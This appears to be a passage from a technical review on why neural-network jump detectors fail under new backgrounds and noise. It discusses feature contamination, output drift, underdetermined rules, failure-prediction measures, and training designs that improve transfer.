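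*Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions* (Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small convolutional network to find the best transformation of the readings, including when the noise in one reading depends on the noise in others. The training data contained only noise, and a formula supplied the shape of the signal. The training objective was to maximise the information about the signal that a weighted sum of the transformed readings could extract. In simulated Cauchy noise, the resulting detector almost matched the theoretical optimum with 1,024 readings but fell somewhat short with 128.

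They also cut 10,000 readings from a magnetic sensor into 78 sequences of 128 readings. They added a weak periodic signal to recordings whose noise contained sharp spikes. The detector clearly outperformed three alternatives, all of which first removed linear correlations. One then left the readings unchanged, another cut them off at three standard deviations, and the third kept only their signs.

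These tests used periodic signals with a known period. The same formula could describe a jump at a known position, but Zschetzsche and colleagues did not test this case. An unknown position would also require a search.

The best transformation for weak jumps can work badly for very large ones. Suppose a signal of 100 readings in Cauchy noise jumps from 0 to 2 at the midpoint. After the transformation in the table, the average rises by 0.5, which gives a CUSUM value of 3.5 standard deviations. If the signal jumps to 28 instead, the transformed average rises by only 0.07 and the CUSUM value is about 0.5 standard deviations. The detector would probably miss the larger jump because it treats all the readings after the jump as outliers. More readings would help, and Zschetzsche and colleagues expect many practical transformations to remain reliable for strong signals in long recordings.

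### Features that have nothing to do with the label

Backgrounds can interfere with a detector even when they never helped to predict the label in training. Zhang and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call feature contamination. In their mathematical model, each input combines core features, whose sign always matches the label, with background features that are independent of the label. The strength of each background feature lies between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the test. The core features stay the same, so a network that used only them would still classify every test input correctly.

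The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its weights start at random values, so some units respond slightly more to one class than to the other. Training strengthens this difference until such a unit is active for almost every example of one class and almost none of the other.

A training step changes a unit's weights only in response to examples that activate the unit. Examples from the unit's own class add a little of their features to its weights, and examples from the other class subtract a little of theirs. Background features are equally strong in both classes, so they would cancel out if the unit were active equally often for both. But the unit is active almost only for its own class, so it accumulates background features along with core ones.

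A made-up network with two units shows why this matters. Let c be 1 for a jump and −1 for no jump, and let b be the strength of a background feature. One unit computes c + b and the other computes −c + b, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network's score is the first output minus the second, and a positive score means "jump".

| Background b | Score with a jump | Score without a jump |
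|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (as in training) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the background b falls to −1, both units switch off and the score no longer depends on the jump. The network therefore can't detect the jump, even though it learned the right feature.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, after enough training, the model's average loss is close to zero on inputs from the training source but remains substantial when the background shifts, even with a penalty on large weights. They also prove that a network without ReLU units hardly accumulates background features, because all its units respond to both classes. In simulations, contamination by background features also occurred with other nonlinear units, other training algorithms and more complicated relationships between the core features and the label.

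The theorem is about the hinge loss, which penalises even correct answers if their scores are between −1 and 1, so it doesn't show how often the network gives the wrong answer. In the two-unit example, the scores of 0.5 and −0.5 are correct, but each has a loss of 0.5. The model also assumes that each background feature has a positive average in training. If a slow wave pushed a reading up as often as down, its additions to a unit's weights would roughly cancel out.

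For jumps, the risk seems greatest when all the training signals lie well above zero and nobody rescales them. The hidden units in the exact CUSUM network ignore the overall level because their weights add up to zero. Training may produce units whose weights do not add up to zero, and lower readings from another sensor could then switch some of them off. Anyone with access to a trained detector can check for such units by adding up each first-layer unit's weights.

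The evidence from real images is less direct. Zhang and colleagues used six versions of CLIP and other large pre-trained image networks as teachers. For each teacher, they trained a student with the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's internal representations. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and tested it on eight collections of unfamiliar images.

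The student networks did about as well as their teachers on familiar data. On the unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did even worse on two other collections. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain this, since a student that copies its teacher's representations should use the same shortcuts.

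The experiment shows that good representations on familiar data are not enough for a network to succeed on new signals, but it does not show that contamination is the reason. The student copied the teacher only on the training images, so it could have learned a shortcut that the teacher never used but that produced the same representations on those images.

In another test, researchers surrounded small photographs with red pixels whose colour had no relation to the label. Pictures of the features the network had learned then showed clear colour differences. This supports the claim that networks learn irrelevant properties, but it doesn't show that these properties caused errors.

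### Scores that drift towards a constant

Contamination can weaken a network's response to the right feature, and very unfamiliar inputs may weaken its response to all features. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight data sets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to approach a constant.

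One proposed explanation is that the weights in a trained network make each layer respond strongly to only a few combinations of its inputs, the ones that matter in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs often match these combinations poorly, so their internal representations shrink from layer to layer. The values that remain come mainly from the biases, constants that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input. Measurements in networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs agreed with this explanation.

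The constant is usually close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input. With cross-entropy, that answer is the proportion of each label in the training data, so it depends on how common jumps were in training:

- If half the training signals had a jump, the score drifts towards 0.5, which is also the usual threshold. Tiny differences then decide the answer.
- If one in 100 had a jump, the score drifts towards 0.01. The detector reports no jump, however large the jump is.

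The second failure is harder to notice because a detector that no longer works reports no jumps, just as a working one does when it finds none. A detector trained on equal numbers can fail in the same way if its user has raised the threshold to allow for rare jumps. Giving false alarms more weight in training, as Li and colleagues suggest, also changes the constant. If a false alarm counts nine times as much as a missed jump, the constant falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

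As the noise grows, the readings contain less information about whether there was a jump, so the ideal score also drifts towards the constant. The network's drift is a mistake when the background is unfamiliar but the jump is still easy to detect.

The drift towards the constant has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found no drift for images they had altered to mislead the network. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding isolated bright and dark pixels moved them away from it. The added pixels raised the estimated ages, perhaps because the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

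Unfamiliar backgrounds could have a similar effect on jump detectors. In the earlier example, a slow wave without a jump had a much higher CUSUM value than the jump, so a network that computed CUSUM would become more confident on this unfamiliar signal. Kang and colleagues limit the size of the inputs in their mathematical analysis. Rescaling each signal to run from 0 to 1 would do the same for a jump detector, but it would not make a slow wave resemble a flat signal.

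Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make networks more cautious. A network predicted the reward for each possible answer instead of classifying the image directly. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the averages will decline to answer. In the experiments, the network declined more often as the images became less familiar, and it earned a higher reward than an ordinary classifier, which almost never declined.

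For a jump detector trained on equal numbers of signals with and without jumps, either answer earns an average reward of −1.5, so it too should decline when a signal is very unfamiliar. But if only one training signal in 100 has a jump, answering "no jump" earns 0.95 on average, and the detector would give that answer instead of declining.

### What the training range cannot settle

A more basic cause of some failures is that several rules fit the training data but only one is right for the new signals. The step, ramp and spike example showed this for jump detectors. Aguilar and colleagues make the general argument and illustrate it with the sine function. We discussed the argument's statistical limit earlier.

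Between −π and π, a polynomial with terms in x, x³, x⁵, x⁷ and x⁹ can stay within 0.007 of the sine curve. If measurements in this range had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even the best test would need about 19,000 of them to identify the right curve 84 per cent of the time, whichever curve produced them. At 3π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

The researchers gave three models noise-free values of the sine function between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One was an ordinary network trained from scratch. The other two, TabPFN for tables of data and TimesFM for forecasting time series, were pre-trained, and their weights stayed fixed. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct values. Always answering zero would give an error of 100 per cent.

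| Model | Given x | Given sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9 | 0.3 |
| TabPFN | 226.2 | 0.1 |
| TimesFM | 8.9 | 1.0 |

Both versions of the ordinary network had an error of 0.3 per cent within the training range, so nothing there indicated that one would fail. The sine and cosine help because they take the same values in every cycle. A new x produces inputs that the model has already seen, so the model does not need to extrapolate.

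TimesFM did fairly well even without this help, but it had not identified the sine from the data, because it also continued data from the polynomial as a wave. Its error was 9.5 per cent measured against the sine and 99.8 per cent measured against the polynomial. Its tendency to produce waves must have come from its design or earlier training, and helped only when the right continuation was a wave.

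A network can be given the right features and still fail on new data. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict the orbital periods of planets from the sizes of their orbits and the masses of their stars. They used 1,881 planets orbiting their stars at less than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and tested the models on 481 planets further out. With logarithms of both inputs, the law that governs orbits becomes a straight-line relationship. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 4.2 per cent on the closer planets and 3.8 per cent on the distant ones. A neural network with the same inputs fitted the closer planets almost as well, with an error of 4.4 per cent, but it did not continue the straight line to the distant ones, where its error was 60.9 per cent.

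The wrong rule can even fit the training data better than the right one. In a test with artificial periodic data, the researchers supplied waves whose frequency was 10 per cent too low. The error was 0.004 within the training range but 0.258 outside it. With the correct frequency, the error was 0.008 both within and outside the range.

The statistical limit applies only when the noise is large relative to the difference between the candidate rules, so it does not cover all of these experiments. The sine example has no noise, so exact values would in principle distinguish the two functions, but the network's training did not find the right continuation.

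The argument also doesn't imply that networks usually choose the wrong rule. Training favours some rules over others, and the favoured rule may happen to work on the new signals. This apparently happened when jump detectors trained on normally distributed noise worked on Cauchy noise.

One remedy is to choose between models using held-back data from just outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues used this method to choose between four sets of inputs in 300 trials with the sine, and it selected the sine and cosine every time. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests each model on held-out parts of the training range, selected them in 81.3 per cent of trials. For jumps, one might train on heights up to 1.2 and choose the detector that does best on heights between 1.2 and 1.5. This tests whether a rule extends to larger jumps, but not whether it works on a new kind of background.

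### Forecasting failure from familiar data

Even when familiar data can't settle which rule is right, they may help forecast failure, because a trained network is a fixed function and its internal representations can contain information that its accuracy does not show. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements of these representations that could predict failure, which they compare to blood pressure or cholesterol as signs of future illness.

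Researchers trained several kinds of image network on ten classes of object, varying the training settings. Every network correctly classified at least 88 per cent of test images from those classes. The researchers then froze the networks, trained a new linear classifier on each network's internal representations, and tested it on classes that were not in the original training data. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes could differ greatly in accuracy on the new ones.

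Two geometric measures predicted these differences better than accuracy did. A network represents the images of one class as a cloud of points. The "effective dimension" is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud extends that matter for separating the classes. The "effective utility" is lower when the network has compressed the clouds more than it needs to. Networks with low values on both tended to do worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had become too specialised in the original task.

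They next applied the measures to 20 publicly available network designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. When the two measures clearly pointed to one set of weights, that set did better on new tasks in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time.

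These figures overstate how informative the measures are. The 37 per cent matches 67 correct choices out of the 180 comparisons for all 20 designs. It also implies that the older weights usually did better. On the 126 comparisons with a clear verdict, always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times, only seven fewer than the geometric measures. The whole difference comes from one design, for which the measures correctly favoured the newer weights.

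A jump detector also has a different task: it must recognise the same class in new conditions, without a new classifier trained on examples from those conditions. The closest test in the study used familiar classes of object in noisy, pixelated or otherwise altered images. Accuracy on normal images was usually the best predictor of success in that test. In the study of phases of matter, by contrast, the networks that failed on disordered chains had slightly higher accuracy on familiar ones. So far, neither accuracy nor geometry has reliably predicted success under this kind of change.

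These results are compatible with the argument from the sine function. A measurement of a network can predict failure if past networks with similar values tended to fail on similar changes in the signals. But it cannot determine which of two rules new signals will follow, and the prediction may be wrong for a new kind of change.

A network's representations may change a lot during training without the network learning useful features. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) separates the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the representations change, from the quality of the features. It measures quality by how much the trained network improves on a simplified version that keeps its initial features.

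Researchers compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones, which give a network nothing to learn that applies to new data. Most measures of strength did not reliably distinguish the two. In one experiment with an artificial task, a measure rose more for correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But the difference vanished when they changed the scale of the network's output, even though the error on new data hardly changed.

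Memorising individual signals can change a jump detector's representations as much as learning to recognise jumps does. A network can also do well while its representations change little, if its random starting features already suit the task. Training a second detector on shuffled labels is a useful control for any proposed measure of whether the first has learned the jump. If the measure has the same value for both detectors, it cannot show that the first has learned the jump.

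Göring and colleagues calculate their measure of quality from test data that come from the same source as the training data, so, like test accuracy, it can't detect a shortcut that works throughout that source.

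## What makes transfer more likely?

The most direct way to steer a network towards the jump is to change its training signals so that nothing else predicts the label. Restricting what the network can compute, or stopping its training earlier, can also help. All of these methods have drawbacks, often lower sensitivity.

### Randomising incidental features

In the linear two-cue model, training ended with the weights w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1 when both cues agreed with every label. Suppose we then continue training on signals in which cue 1 is +3 or −3 at random, while cue 2 still equals the label. The average loss is now

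½(9w₁² + (w₂ − 1)²)

so any weight on cue 1 makes the predictions worse. With a step size of 0.1, the first step cuts w₁ from 0.3 to 0.03, while w₂ takes 21 steps to pass 0.9. The large amplitude that made cue 1 easy to learn also makes it quick to unlearn.

For a jump detector, the equivalent is to add a random constant to every training signal. Chen and Chen did this to repair networks that failed when the starting level changed. The constants need the same distribution in signals with jumps and in flat signals. If the constants ranged from −10 to 10 in signals with jumps but from −1 to 1 in flat signals, a large constant would still indicate a jump. The constants should also be negative as often as positive, because feature contamination can occur when a background feature has a positive average, even if it carries no information about the label.

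Randomisation only covers the features someone thought to vary, over the range they chose. A network trained with constants between −10 and 10 may ignore constants in that range and still fail when the constant is 50.

### Training on broad simulations

A more ambitious approach is to simulate so many kinds of signal that real ones fall among them. Berghaus, Cvejoski and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Foundation Inference Models for Markov Jump Processes* for systems that stay in one state for a random time and then jump to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They trained one network on 45,000 simulated systems with two to six states. The simulations varied the jump rates, the possible transitions and the observation times, and 1 per cent of the observations had the wrong state. The network had to estimate the jump rates, not detect jumps.

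They then applied the network, without retraining, to data of very different origin. One data set came from a simulated particle in a force field that switches on and off. All three parameters had a true value of 1. The network's estimates led to values of 1.11, 0.99 and 0.98, and a model trained on those data gave 1.06, 1.17 and 1.14. For recordings of the current through a viral ion channel, the network estimated that the channel spends about 72 per cent of its time in its top state, compared with 67 and 73 per cent for two models trained on the recordings. The estimates agreed less closely for alanine dipeptide, a small molecule. The network estimated its slowest relaxation time at 0.61 nanoseconds, while two models trained on the molecule's data gave 0.77 and 1.92 nanoseconds.

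These systems differ physically, but the network received similar inputs from all of them. Another method first had to convert continuous recordings, such as the ion current, into sequences of discrete states. That step removes the scale, the background and much of the noise, the incidental features that cause trouble for jump detectors. The experiment is therefore good evidence of transfer to new patterns of jumping, but weak evidence of transfer in detecting jumps.

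The network was also limited by the simulations it was trained on. Its estimates got worse when the fastest jump rate was more than about a thousand times the slowest, which was rare in training. They also seemed to get worse when the network received far more observations at once than it had in training.

A network that splits signals into their components provides a cleaner test of variety. In *IDSD*, Huijben, Karel and colleagues (2026) trained it on noisy synthetic mixtures of steady waves, waves with changing amplitude or frequency, and intermittent bursts. They compared training sets with a fixed number of components per signal to one in which the number varied. The table gives the median error relative to the size of the true components, so 0 is perfect.

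| Components in each training signal | Error on signals with 2 components | Error on signals with 5 components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.284 |
| 5 | 0.261 | 0.256 |
| Varied from 1 to 5 | 0.173 | 0.252 |

On each test set, the network trained on varied signals did at least as well as the specialist for that set. But both test sets lie within the range of its training signals, so the comparison doesn't show how well it does on signals outside that range.

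One test used a tide gauge recording from Hawaii of the March 2011 tsunami, and the network had to separate the tide from the tsunami. Trained only on synthetic signals, the network had an average error of 0.246, against 0.283 for the best competing method, so its training did transfer to this recording. Further training on a month of ordinary tides from the same gauge reduced the error to 0.172. However, this was only one recording, and an official forecast stood in for the true tide.

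### When narrow training is enough

Broad training isn't always necessary. In *Neural Network–Guided Parameter-Space Constraints for Gravitational-Wave Searches from Binary Black Holes*, Verma, Reza and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell gravitational waves from noise. Its training signals came only from a template bank, the collection of calculated waveforms that search programs compare with their data. In tests, the network recognised 99.8 per cent of 5,000 signals with randomly drawn black-hole masses and spins, and 99.9 per cent of 5,000 noise samples.

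The test signals were new but similar to those the network had learned from. Search teams space the templates so closely that any signal in the chosen range of masses and spins matches at least one template to at least 97 per cent. The test signals came from the same range and waveform model, with the same kind of simulated Gaussian noise. Verma and colleagues leave tests with real detector noise for future work. An earlier gravitational-wave network did worse when the glitches came from other search programs.

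A training set has to be broad enough for the signals the detector will receive. If an instrument always has the same noise and a constant background, a narrow training set that covers the possible heights and positions of jumps may be enough.

### Ramps and spikes as hard negatives

Hard negatives, which resemble jumps but have the label "no jump", show the network where the class ends, which variety among signals with jumps doesn't do. Four simple rules, each with one threshold, can illustrate this on noise-free signals of 100 readings. The jumps have height 1 and come at the midpoint. The ramps rise steadily by 2 over the whole signal, and the spikes have height 1 and last for one reading.

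| Training signals without a jump | Rules that can still fit every label |
|---|---|
| Flat | CUSUM, difference between neighbours, range, CUSUM with a straight line removed |
| Flat and spikes | CUSUM, CUSUM with a straight line removed |
| Flat and ramps | Difference between neighbours, CUSUM with a straight line removed |
| Flat, spikes and ramps | CUSUM with a straight line removed |

Including ramps rules out plain CUSUM as a way to detect jumps, because a ramp scores slightly higher (5.05) than a jump (5.0). Including spikes rules out the neighbour rule, because a spike and a jump both contain a difference of 1 between neighbouring values.

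Networks can also combine rules. A detector that reports a jump when both CUSUM and the neighbour difference are high would fit all the labels in the last row, since ramps have a low neighbour difference and spikes have a low CUSUM. But it would also report a jump for a spike on top of a ramp. The training set should therefore include hard negatives in combination as well as separately.

Ramps also have to appear in signals with jumps. If they occur only in signals without jumps, the network can use a slope as a shortcut to the label "no jump" and may miss every jump on a sloping background.

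A general model from Li and colleagues makes the role of the background explicit. They write a signal as

X = Zβ + c_τφ + Γξ

where the columns of Z are the possible background shapes, c_τ is the shape of the change, φ is its size and Γξ is the noise. For an ordinary jump, Z has a single column of ones, so the likelihood-ratio test ignores the starting level. If we add a column containing 1, 2, 3 and so on, the test ignores straight slopes too. Putting the same ramps in both groups of training signals should push a network in the same direction, although the theorem only shows that a network can represent the test.

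Ignoring more kinds of background reduces sensitivity. Allowing for any straight line halves the expected score of a jump at the midpoint. But for a jump of height 1 after the fifth reading, the score falls only from 2.2 to 2.0, because a line fits such an early jump poorly.

No one seems to have published a comparison of the rules the same jump detector learns when trained with and without ramps or spikes. Li and colleagues trained a five-class network that learned to separate jumps from slopes, but they didn't train a version without slopes. *Deep learning model solves change point detection for multiple change types* (2022) claims that, with careful adaptation, a network can "learn to detect the change itself" when changes take several forms. In that paper, the readings after a change come from a fixed list of distributions, so the claim doesn't cover kinds of change outside the list.

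### Building indifference into the network

Researchers can remove a feature from a network's input, or design the network so that it can't respond to the feature, instead of teaching it to ignore the feature. This works however widely the feature varies, but it discards information.

| Operation | What the network can no longer use | Another cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | The absolute level | The mean is unreliable when the noise has extreme values |
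| Rescaling to run from 0 to 1 | The absolute level and the absolute height of the jump | One extreme reading can shrink the jump |
| Convolution, keeping only each filter's largest response | The position of the jump | Short filters average too few readings |
| Differencing neighbouring readings | The starting level | The jump becomes a single spike in stronger noise |

Subtracting the mean removes almost no information useful for detecting jumps, since CUSUM ignores the absolute level. But subtracting the median is safer, because in Cauchy noise the average of 100 readings varies as much as a single reading.

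Rescaling discards more information. Without noise, a jump from 0 to 0.01 and a jump from 0 to 100 become identical, so the network can't report only jumps above a certain height. With noise, it can still use the height relative to the noise. Berghaus and colleagues get around a similar problem with time by dividing all observation times by the longest one, then converting the network's estimated rates back to the original units. A jump detector could likewise estimate the height on the rescaled signal and multiply it by the original range. Supplying the range as an extra input would also work, but the network could then use it as a shortcut.

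A convolutional network that keeps only each filter's largest response can't learn that jumps come after reading 50. But for a jump of height 1 in noise with a standard deviation of 1, a filter that compares ten readings with the next ten has an expected score of only 2.2, while comparing the two halves of the signal gives 5.0. The short filter is less likely to mistake a slope for a jump, because it gives the ramp that rises by 2 a score of 0.45, compared with 5.05 for the full comparison.

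Huijben and colleagues found that their decomposition network performed much better with convolution, where the filters slide along the signal's frequencies. The convolutional network, with about 124,000 weights, had an error of 0.187 on signals with two components, compared with 0.554 for a plain layered network with about 395,000 weights. The designs differ in other ways too, and the test signals came from the same generator as the training signals. The researchers also warn that, even with convolution, the network might select bands that are too narrow in much longer signals, because these have a finer frequency resolution.

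Differencing loses only the starting level, because adding up the differences restores everything else. But the network has to learn to add them up. To compute the CUSUM value at the midpoint, it needs weights that rise steadily from 0.1 on the first difference to 5 on the fiftieth, then fall back to 0.1 on the last. A network that responds only to one large difference would lose the benefit of averaging.

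### Filtering the internal features

The same operations can also act inside a network. In *Deep Edge Filter*, Lee, Lee and Kwak (2025) suggest that the slowly varying part of a network's internal features mostly reflects the source of the data, such as the lighting, while the rapidly varying part reflects the content. At one layer, their filter computes a moving average of each feature across the image and subtracts it.

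Image networks were trained with and without the filter, then tested on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. On a collection with ten classes, the filter raised a convolutional network's accuracy on corrupted images from 49.6 to 57.7 per cent and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 91.9 to 90.8 per cent. With 100 classes, accuracy rose more on corrupted images, from 26.2 to 36.4 per cent, but fell from 69.8 to 65.4 per cent on clean ones. Replacing the filter with a plain moving average, which keeps the slow part instead, reduced accuracy on the corrupted ten-class images to 39.7 per cent.

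Updating the networks' normalisation averages using the corrupted images provides much of the same benefit without the filter. After this update, the ordinary ten-class network reached 73.8 per cent and the filtered one 75.3 per cent. Unlike the filter, however, the update requires data from the new source.

The filter's position matters too. Placing it in an early layer of an image transformer reduced accuracy by up to 21 percentage points. In a sound classifier, its effect ranged from −2.0 to +3.6 points without a clear pattern. Each arrangement requires training from scratch, and Lee and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

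Putting such a filter too early would be risky for jumps. When a signal steps from 0 to 1, subtracting a three-reading moving average leaves −0.33 just before the jump, 0.33 just after it and 0 elsewhere. This removes the lasting difference in level that separates a jump from noise. The filter might do less harm in a later layer, because earlier layers could already have compared the averages of longer stretches.

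### Stopping in the middle of training

The features a network learns can also depend on when training stops. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. They proved that early in training, the influential units line up along a few directions, which depend on the data, not the number of units. For data with an XOR pattern, and under an assumption they checked in simulations, further training made all other features negligible by comparison. They therefore suspected that features from the middle of training would be more useful for new data.

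One experiment used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, the digit always indicated the class of the photograph, but in the new images the two were unrelated. At various points in training, the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to recognise the photographs from the network's internal features for the new images. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45 per cent, compared with around 90 per cent for a network trained on photographs alone. Its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data.

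This drop occurred when the classifier had a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. Information about the photographs had apparently weakened but not disappeared. The method also needs labelled examples from the new source, so this isn't transfer without retraining.

Early stopping can do harm when the shortcut sometimes fails. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, units switched from the shortcut to the jump only after about 500 steps, and in the first two-cue example, the reliable cue took over slowly. Stopping too soon would preserve the shortcut in both cases. A good stopping time therefore depends on how often the training signals contradict the shortcut, and choosing it requires signals in which the shortcut doesn't hold.

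### A training design for a jump detector

The following design would test whether these methods teach a network to detect jumps. Each signal has 100 readings, and the generator produces signals in pairs. Both signals in a pair have the same background, noise and spikes, but only one has a jump, so the background and noise can't predict the label. Jumps go up or down equally often, and both jumps and spikes stay at least ten readings from the ends, where they could be ambiguous.

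The network receives the raw readings, because rescaling them could let it succeed without learning. Some variations appear only in the data used to choose the stopping time and other settings, and others appear only in the final test.

| Property | Training | Choosing settings | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Constant, straight line, wave with up to one cycle | Exponential decay | Wave with three cycles |
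| Starting level | −10 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 50 |
| Noise | Normal, independent or correlated | Laplace | Cauchy |
| Jump height | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 6 to 8 |
| Length of spikes | One reading | Two readings | Three readings |

In every background, neighbouring readings differ by less than 0.4, so none contains anything like a jump. The jumps have to be fairly large because the detector must ignore so much background variation. In independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a jump of height 1 at the midpoint stands out by only about 3.5 standard deviations if the background can include any straight line and a one-cycle wave, compared with 10 on a constant background. A jump of height 2 stands out by about 7 standard deviations against the same varied background, which should be enough for reliable detection.

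The final test changes one property at a time, so that a failure can be traced to its cause, and then changes all of them together. For each change, a second set of networks trains on the new signals to show what accuracy is possible.

To fill the gap in the evidence on hard negatives, the experimenter would use four versions of the training set, all the same size. The first has only constant backgrounds without spikes. To the first, the second adds the lines and waves, the third adds only the spikes, and the fourth adds everything. The experimenter would train 20 networks on each version from different random starting weights, because only 5 networks in 100 transferred in the study of phases of matter.

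It is best to define failure before running the test. The main measure is how often a random signal with a jump scores higher than a random signal without one. If networks trained on the new signals reach 98 per cent and the transferred networks only 80 per cent, transfer has failed, however accurate the transferred networks were on familiar signals. If the transferred networks also reach 98 per cent but raise many false alarms, their threshold is wrong for the new source, so they have failed as ready-made detectors but may still have learned the jump. If only a few of the 20 networks succeed, networks can learn the right rule from the training set but do not do so reliably.

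If networks transfer after training on the fourth version but not the first, a useful detector is possible. That result would still contradict the hypothesis that training on jumps is enough to learn the jump.
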